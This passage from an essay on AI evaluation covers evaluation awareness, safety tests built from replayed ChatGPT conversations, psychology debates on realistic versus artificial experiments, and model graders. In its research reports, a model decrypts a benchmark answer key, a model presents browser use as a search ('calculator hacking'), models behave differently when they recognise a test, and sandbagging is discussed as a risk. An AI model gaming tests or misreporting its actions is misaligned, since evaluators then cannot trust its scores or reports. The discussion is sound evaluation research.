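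A question's format is also decent evidence of its purpose, since few people who want an answer supply four options. The experiment undermines the claim that probes had found an abstract idea of being tested, but benchmarks still have a problem. If a model behaves differently whenever a question has lettered options, its scores will be misleading whatever the reason.

### What models say about the same prompts

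Devbunova never asked Llama whether it thought the prompts were tests, so the probe results don't directly measure its stated beliefs. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 32 open models that question, using the same four sets of prompts. The best AUROC was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.491, no better than guessing, although it had reached 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts. It correctly classified more than 90% of the real benchmark items but almost none of the user messages rewritten to look like them. Its answers therefore followed format, much as the standard probe did. The comparison didn't include the leading commercial models, which may rely less on format.

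A model can also remark on a test without being asked. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for such remarks in six open models' replies to 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark. A language model acting as judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies. The correlation between the judge's grades and a probe's scores never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the models the probe did no better than a random direction.

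There were so few remarks that the probe had little to predict. The grades are also doubtful, because the two grading scales can't have been measuring the same thing. On a scale from 0 to 3, about 3% to 6% of the replies from the fully trained Olmo models scored above zero. On a scale from 0 to 100, 57% to 67% of the same replies did, mostly with scores near the top.

### Tests made from real conversations

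One response is to stop writing test prompts and reuse what people sent. OpenAI researchers proposed such production evaluations in December 2025. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a larger version in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each one off after a user's message.
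3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Have a model judge check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about having used a tool.
5. After release, run the same checks on real conversations to see whether the predicted rates were right.

Williams and colleagues tested whether a model could recognize these replayed conversations by asking GPT-5.2 to classify them, along with real conversations and ordinary tests. They also searched the written reasoning behind the replies for mentions of grading or oversight. The table gives percentages.

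| | Called a test when asked | Reasoning mentions grading or oversight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4 | 0.12 |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1 | 0.08 |
| AIME, a mathematics exam | 99.9 | 1.5 |
| SWE-bench | 100 | 29 |
| Tests for scheming | 100 | 62 |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100 | 76 |

When asked, GPT-5.2 identified nearly all the ordinary tests, and its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious cues in their format. But it seldom thought about grading while solving AIME problems, so a model's ability to recognize a test when asked is a poor guide to whether it thinks about being tested while it works. The real conversations it mistook for tests came mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments, like the person in Quriosity who asked about a convex mirror.

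The near-equal rates for real and replayed conversations are encouraging, but they don't prove that a model can't tell the two apart. Williams and colleagues asked whether each conversation was a test, not whether it was a replay. GPT-5.2 was also continuing conversations that GPT-5.2 had started, whereas the method normally has a new model read an older model's replies. Li and colleagues found that the original model's style still had an influence after they replaced up to nine of the last messages.

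Agents are harder to replay because their work depends on files and websites that may have changed. OpenAI therefore had a language model imitate the tools' responses. Another model then saw a real and a simulated run side by side and had to pick the real one. At first, it wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. Once the imitating model had access to the original run, the code and records of past tool responses, that rose to 49.5%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

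Replaying real conversations produced useful forecasts, but not consistently. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues report that their typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. Their worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product.

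### Private conversations and rare failures

The sample leaves out users who don't let their data be used to improve models, as well as temporary chats, business accounts and API requests. It also excludes conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. The rates could therefore be wrong for a company whose staff mostly upload documents.

Outside researchers can't use the private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried WildChat as a substitute, replaying about 100,000 of its conversations. Williams and colleagues put the average error at a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. The WildChat result is good for conversations from 2023 and 2024, but the dataset contains little agentic work. For the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agentic work, Sheahan and Carroll found errors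 about 37 times as large as for the others.

Rare failures are a problem even with full access. If a failure occurs in a share r of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a random sample of n is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−rn)

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Raising that chance to 95% would require about 30 million conversations. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at failures that occur once in 200,000 messages. It continues to use prompts designed to provoke rare failures, although these prompts are more likely to look like tests.

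### Effects on capability scores

There is little direct evidence that recognizing a test changes how many questions a model gets right. The clearest case comes from BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Heidari and colleagues describe two instances in which Claude Opus 4.6, after failing to find the answer by searching, worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. It tried and failed to do this in 16 other instances.

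The effect on the score was tiny. Anthropic flagged 11 solutions that the model had reached in unintended ways, blocked the leaks and reran those problems. The model still got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Only two of the 11 original solutions came from decrypting the key.

A model could also do worse on a test on purpose, for example to hide a dangerous skill. Li and colleagues mention this risk but don't measure it. Measuring it would require comparing a model's performance on the same problem in test-like and ordinary wording, with nothing else changed. Even a large gap between a benchmark score and performance in use wouldn't show that a model did worse on purpose, because missing details and differences between the API and the chat product can also lower scores.

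### Effects on conduct

Researchers have found conflicting results on whether models behave better when a prompt looks like a test. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to issue a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of requests when given no introduction, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Both introductions made the models more cautious, so the results don't show that models behave well only for graders. Across all the introductions tested, 21 of 140 comparisons showed a significant change when a model judge scored the responses, but only one did when a keyword search scored them.

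Other experiments rewrite test prompts to look more like real use. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) found that this increased honest replies and refusals and reduced deception. If models behaved better when they recognized a test, the rewriting should have had the opposite effect.

Experiments that edit the model's written reasoning address the question more directly, because researchers can insert or remove a thought about being tested without changing the task. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one paper in which such edits changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which they had at most small effects on open models' answers. Heidari and colleagues add that, for the open model Kimi K2.5, thoughts about being tested increased refusals on a safety benchmark.

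These differences may reflect the models, the tasks or both, so a correction worked out for one model's safety score can't be applied to another's. Watching for remarks about tests isn't a complete safeguard either. Heidari and colleagues describe an experiment in which models scored as safer after training on documents about how evaluations are designed, yet never mentioned being tested.

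## Should a capability test resemble everyday use?

Replaying real conversations gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested and brings the test closer to what people ask. These advantages don't necessarily mean that testers should build every test this way. Psychologists argued for decades over whether experiments should resemble ordinary life, and some of the best-known experiments in their field don't resemble it at all.

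### Sampling situations as well as people

The psychologist Egon Brunswik thought other psychologists were inconsistent. They tested many people because one person's results might not hold for others, but they often put all of them in a single artificial situation and then drew conclusions about situations in general. Brunswik argued that researchers should sample situations the way they sample people, and he called this representative design.

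For a study Brunswik published in 1944, an experimenter accompanied a student through her normal days, stopping her at intervals to ask her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. Her estimates correlated almost perfectly with the real sizes. People had done much worse in laboratory experiments that hid the usual clues to distance. These results don't conflict, because the studies measured different things. Brunswik measured how well someone judges sizes across a sample of daily situations, though he tested only one person. The laboratory experiments showed which clues such judgements depend on.

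Brunswik also introduced the term "ecological validity", by which he meant how closely a clue tracks what it indicates in a person's surroundings. For example, objects higher up in a person's view are usually further away, so height is a clue to distance, and its ecological validity is the correlation between the two in that person's surroundings. By the 1970s other psychologists were using the term differently, for how realistic an experiment was or how far its results held outside the laboratory. In *Ecological Validity: Then and Now* (1998), Kenneth Hammond, a former student of Brunswik's, objected to the change.

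Brunswik's representative design requires more than realism. A benchmark's questions must be drawn from those people actually ask, so invented questions don't qualify, however natural they sound. In his original sense of ecological validity, a benchmark score is a clue, and its validity is its correlation with what the reader wants to know. If the reader wants to know how people vote on Chatbot Arena, GSM8K's invented word problems have more ecological validity (a correlation of 0.78) than BoolQ's real Google queries (0.37).

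### Five departures from realistic data

In a 2020 paper, de Vries and colleagues describe how researchers should build a program that people direct in ordinary language. Researchers should first find people who need help with a task and record them working with a hidden human who plays the program. They should then train a model on the recordings and have the same kind of people try it. De Vries and colleagues list five ways benchmarks depart from this procedure.

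| Departure | Example | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic language | A program writes the questions in CFQ, a test of database queries | One question asks about a sibling's marriage and four people's influences in a single sentence |
| Artificial task | Room2Room gives a robot directions through a house, turn by turn | Owners would name a chore and leave the route to the robot |
| No prospective users | Sighted workers wrote VQA's questions about photographs | When blind people asked their own questions, 21% required reading text in the picture |
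| Scripts and priming | MultiWOZ told people what to book | One wrote "I need a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese" |
| Single exchanges | Natural Questions and MS MARCO contain one question at a time | In a small study of people questioning a database, 36% of questions depended on context |

The VQA example has the best evidence because models built for VQA did badly on blind people's questions, especially those that required reading. But blind people's photographs were often blurred or badly framed, so the questions weren't the only difference. For most of the other departures from everyday use, de Vries and colleagues show that the data look odd, but they don't measure whether better scores on them help users.

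Their procedure also begins with a specific group of users and a task, such as business analysts who want figures from a database. They deliberately exclude chatbots meant for entertainment. A general chatbot has hundreds of millions of users with no common task, so a tester can't complete this first step without choosing whose requests count.

Because realistic training data is expensive, they suggest collecting a small realistic set for testing and, if necessary, training on artificial data. They accept that artificial tasks are useful for trying out new ideas, but see no point in chasing small improvements on them, because nobody knows whether those improvements will reach a product.

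Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, argue more broadly that models should be judged by how they affect people's lives, with accuracy as only one part of that judgment. They point out that some of the people affected never use the model. If a doctor has a model write up a consultation, a mistake can harm the patient, but a log of the doctor's requests won't record whether it did. A test that copied users' requests exactly would therefore still not measure that harm.

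### The museum of everything

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares benchmarks that researchers treat as measures of general ability to a museum Grover visits in a 1974 Sesame Street book. The museum claims to show everything in the whole wide world. It has rooms for carrots and for things that can tickle you, and a last door, labeled "Everything Else", that leads outside.

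They focus on ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tests. GLUE's makers gathered 30 proposed tasks by informally asking colleagues, then chose among them using criteria such as licensing and file format. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the photographs came from the United States and 1% from China. Yet Microsoft said passing the human score on GLUE's successor was a milestone toward general AI.

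Averages over such collections are also hard to interpret. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's observation that 80% accuracy might be enough for sorting irises, but someone about to eat a wild mushroom needs 99% or more.

Raji and colleagues' argument also counts against tests made of users' requests. WildChat's conversations come from whoever used one website, and Raji and colleagues say that adding more datasets won't turn a benchmark into a measure of general ability. They want benchmarks for specific, clearly described tasks. To learn about broader abilities, they recommend other methods, such as varying test items systematically or removing parts of a system to see what each contributes. These methods are often more artificial than an ordinary benchmark.

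The museum comparison goes too far in one respect. No finite set of questions contains everything, but we can still learn something useful about millions of people from a good poll of 1,000 voters, because the pollster draws them at random from a known population. GLUE's makers didn't draw their tasks from any population, which is the fault Brunswik had complained of. This is a bigger problem than GLUE's small size compared with the whole of language.

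### In defense of artificial experiments

The psychologist Douglas Mook defended unrealistic experiments in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983). One of his examples is Harry Harlow's experiment with infant monkeys. According to a common theory, infants become attached to their mothers because their mothers feed them. Harlow gave the monkeys two artificial mothers, a bare wire one that supplied milk and a soft cloth-covered one that didn't. The monkeys spent most of their time clinging to the cloth mother.

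Mook argued that Harlow's experiment with wire mothers didn't need typical monkeys or a natural setting, because Harlow wasn't estimating how monkeys usually behave. The feeding theory predicted what the monkeys would do in the laboratory, and they did something else. When a researcher instead wants to know whether something can happen at all, one clear instance is enough, however strange the setting. Mook agreed that a researcher who wants to predict behavior in a particular place needs a test that resembles the conditions there.

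In *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, Mahzarin Banaji and Robert Crowder (1989) attacked a movement, inspired by Ulric Neisser, to study how people remember things in daily life. They said its supporters had confused realistic methods with results that apply widely, since a realistic study can produce a finding that holds only for the people and occasion studied. Artificial experiments can reveal principles that hold everywhere, and Banaji and Crowder thought daily life was the worst place to separate causes because so many act at once.

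Defenders of everyday research replied that the setting can change the process under study. In an experiment by Stephen Ceci and Urie Bronfenbrenner (1985), children had to take cupcakes out of an oven after half an hour. At home, many checked the clock often at first, then relaxed, and checked again near the end. In the laboratory, children tended to check more and more often. A researcher who had studied children only in the laboratory would have missed their better strategy.

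The comparison of APIs and chat products by Wang and colleagues is a good example of Banaji and Crowder's point, because it used artificial questions to find a gap that affects people who use the product. Hardly anyone asks ChatGPT a question from ARC or WinoGrande. The researchers chose such questions partly because strong models get nearly all of them right through the API, so a drop in the product is easy to see. They used a shortened set of 858 questions, picked from 28,659 for being informative. They would have had trouble measuring a gap of 3.4 points with a sample of real conversations, which have no reference answers.

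### The case for artificial tests of models

The simplest argument for closed questions is that a program can grade them almost for free, by comparing a number or a letter with the reference answer. It will also give the same mark every time. But the marks are reliable only if the reference answers are correct. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. A model that answered all 99 correctly would score about 84%. The researchers selected problems that required several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may differ in the rest of the exam.

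Easy requests also make it hard to tell good models apart. Suppose one model satisfies 98% of everyday requests and another 99%. A tester would need about 2,300 graded replies from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the same two models scored 40% and 60% on a hard test, about 95 from each would be enough. The difference on easy requests still matters to users, because the second model would fail half as often.

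Humanity's Last Exam was created because models had passed 90% on popular tests such as MMLU, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the paper that presents it. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to its 2,500 questions. The organisers tried each question on leading models and rejected it if a model got it right (University of Sydney, 2026). This selection partly explains the low early scores. A score of 10% on the exam doesn't mean that a model would fail 90% of experts' questions in general.

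Some abilities rarely show up in ordinary chats. In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since the nineteenth century. A sample of a million ChatGPT messages would have shown little sign of this ability, since few people ask for such a proof and a typical user couldn't tell a correct one from nonsense. The same is true of dangerous abilities. If a model learned to break into a power company's network, its average score on requests for recipes and cover letters wouldn't change, so somebody has to test for that ability directly.

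### What a success or a failure shows

Claims about usefulness and claims about ability need different evidence. Whether a chatbot will help a company's customers depends on how often it can answer their questions, so testing that claim requires a sample of what they ask. A single success is enough to show that a model can find a flaw in a program, provided the tester can rule out luck and memorization.

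| | If the model succeeds | If the model fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial item | It can do this task in these conditions, unless it guessed or remembered the answer | It may lack the ability, or the wording, the format or the reference answer may be at fault |
| Everyday request | One user got what they needed, and a proper sample of such requests shows how often that happens | One user didn't, whether or not the model had the ability |

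How much a success proves depends on how unlikely it would be by chance. One correct answer to a four-option question proves very little, because guessing works a quarter of the time. Guessing would get ten in a row right less than once in a million attempts. A long proof that passes a computer check can't be a lucky guess, but the model might have found it in its training data unless nobody had proved the result before.

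Failures on artificial items are weaker evidence. Many of GPT-4o's wrong answers to ChatBench's maths questions, for example, came from having to reply with a single letter. To argue that a model lacks an ability, a tester has to try better instructions, more time and more attempts, and even then a later tester may find the ability. Failures on vague requests have the same weakness, because a model can fail by guessing the user's meaning wrongly.

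The reverse is true for a claim of reliability. If a company says its model always reads numbers in photographs correctly, a single failure refutes the claim, even if the photograph is artificial, but no number of successes can prove it.

### Ceilings and floors

The ceiling of a model's performance is what it can do at its best, and the floor is what it does every time. If a model gets a question right with probability p on each independent attempt, then over k attempts

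chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance of succeeding every time = pᵏ

If a model has a 90% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, but only a 66% chance of succeeding all four times. A report that a model "can solve" a type of problem may refer to the first figure, while a customer whose business runs the task every night cares about the second. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a proposal by Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and their coauthors to measure the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has improved more slowly.

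*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests the low end of model capability with 544 prompts that most people would find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four, an original and its close variants, and a model has to get all four right repeatedly.

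The five best of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try. On the strict measure, which requires consistency across repeated tries and all the variants, they averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). All five got 100% on the most generous measure, which counts success on any of four tries, so they had the ability every family required but sometimes failed to use it. Among all 18 models, the gap between the generous and strict measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

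The strict measure makes models look worse than they are because it counts a family only when all 16 answers are right (four prompts, four tries each). A model that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes at random would pass 61% of families. The best models did much better than that, so their mistakes must be concentrated in certain families. People whose tasks fall outside those families can expect fewer errors than the overall rate suggests. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less there than on text.

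The selection of prompts also lowered scores. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if any of five models failed it at least once in four tries and the failure seemed absurd. Even a question that every model gets right 98% of the time would have a one in three chance of producing a failure in those 20 tries. The 85.8% therefore doesn't estimate how reliably these models handle simple requests in general, just as a score on Humanity's Last Exam doesn't estimate how often they fail experts.

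The prompts also don't resemble everyday use. Few people need to know the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. But a blind person who photographs a medicine bottle needs a model that reads labels correctly every time, and the sign question tests part of that skill. Repeated failure on it would be a good reason not to rely on a model for medicine labels until someone had tested it on them, although success wouldn't prove the model safe for that use.

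### Tasks without a checker

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks whose results are easy to verify and how well it does on open-ended ones. They are mainly concerned with predictions that AI will soon automate AI research. Most tests of whether AI can do such research use tasks with a clear measure of success, and models have improved quickly on these. But much of research consists of deciding what is worth trying and what the results mean.

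A checker helps make a model's ceiling useful even when the model rarely reaches it. If a model finds a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts, 5,000 attempts will produce a valid one more than 99% of the time, and a program that checks proofs can discard the failures. For practical purposes, the model can then prove the theorem. Someone who asks whether to leave their job has no program to pick the best of 5,000 replies. They get one reply, so its typical quality matters more than the best the model could have written.

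*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) provides some evidence for the gap. Agents wrote two research papers, and the researchers asked people who had written existing papers to review them on the scale that AI conferences use, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). One paper got a 2 and the other a 1. The reviewers complained of badly motivated experiments, a lack of new ideas and impenetrable prose. The median estimate among people surveyed had been a 30% chance of at least a weak accept.

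Two rejected papers are weak evidence that agents can't do open-ended research. Kapoor and colleagues say only that their first results "suggest" this, and they plan to repeat the evaluation with newer models. One of the reviewers, Viet Nguyen, made a similar objection to an agent's paper, in which the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no such signal would work. Kapoor and colleagues' project also shows that a test can resemble real work and still be designed to find the best that agents can do, in this case on long, messy tasks.

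### Mixing real and expert-written prompts

A tester who wants to learn about both a model's usefulness and its weaknesses can combine prompts from several sources. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe such a test of how chatbots report the news. They take some prompts from forums and social media and mostly keep the original wording. Experts write others to cover traps that people rarely set by accident. A model writes the rest to fill gaps, and these include versions of a question asked from the opposite political side.

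Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that these aims conflict. Polished expert questions miss the failures that messy wording causes, but a sample of messy questions contains too few risky ones to measure how well a model handles them. A raw average over a mixture of both describes neither ordinary use nor the hard cases. Suppose 1% of requests are risky, and a tester grades 500 of those and 500 ordinary ones. If a model handles 60% of the risky requests and 95% of the ordinary ones well, its raw average is 77.5%. Weighted by how often each kind occurs, its score is 0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 95% ≈ 94.7%. The tester can report 94.7% as the estimate for everyday use and 60% as a warning about risky requests.

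Weighting works only if the tester knows how common each type of prompt is. Nobody knows how often users ask something like an expert's trick question, so a tester can use those prompts to find a weakness but not to estimate how many people will encounter it. The forum posts are also hard to weight, because people write differently to a forum than to a chatbot.

Goldfarb and colleagues aim to keep 65% of the prompts the same from one round to the next, so that they can compare scores over time, and to replace the rest as the news changes. A larger fixed share would make the comparisons more reliable but the test more dated. They keep all the prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. As with FrontierCode, outsiders therefore can't check whether the prompts are any good.

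### Whether model judges can grade open answers

A realistic test produces thousands of open answers, which a model usually grades. People don't always agree on how to grade such answers, so the sensible standard for a model grader is how much two people differ. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) applies this standard to university exams in computer science. On one exam, two human graders marked each of 570 students, and their totals differed by 2.61 points out of 35 on average. The difference ranged from 0.85 points for one pair of graders to 3.55 for another.

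Comparing a model's marks with the two graders' average makes the model look closer to human accuracy than it is, because averaging cancels some of the graders' errors. If graders make independent errors of the same size, a third human of equal skill would be only about 2.3 points from the average, so a model that is 2.61 points away is somewhat worse. Average error also hides strange behavior. Some models in effect refused to grade, giving zero to at least 90% of students.

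Exam graders usually have a solution to compare answers with. The quality of the sources that chatbots cite, which Goldfarb and colleagues studied, is harder to define. They interviewed experts, wrote rules based on the experts' reasoning, and built a judge to apply them. They also asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to devise their own standards from a short description of the task. The table compares each judge with the experts' consensus.

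| | Judge with the experts' rules | Claude Code's own rules | Codex's own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking sources (rank correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Spotting bad sources (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking whole replies by their sourcing (rank correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error on a 100-point scale | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

Goldfarb and colleagues' comparison doesn't quite support their conclusion that a capable model can't make up for missing expertise. A source counted as bad if it fell into certain categories in the experts' rules, such as commercial content, and only one of the judges had seen those rules. The agents may have had a defensible standard of their own. The table does show that a model judge can apply a clear written rule to a single source nearly as an expert would.

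Its results are much weaker for whole replies, and a person choosing a chatbot would see whole-reply scores. A rank correlation of 0.37 means the judge and the experts often disagreed about which of two replies had better sources. Over hundreds of replies, the judge might still rank chatbots correctly, unless it is consistently biased, as GPT-5.5 is toward its own medical answers.

The judge did better on political neutrality, where its yes-or-no verdicts reached an F1 of 0.86 against the experts. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Their agreement fell to 0.65, just below the minimum Goldfarb and colleagues had set, when they had to say which way a biased reply leaned. In disputed cases a senior expert picked one label, which gives the judge a clear target but removes the disagreement that makes a question open. Goldfarb and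 colleagues plan to keep such cases in future and test whether models recognise them as disputed. They have not yet validated a judge for factual accuracy, which is probably the first thing most people want from an answer about the news.
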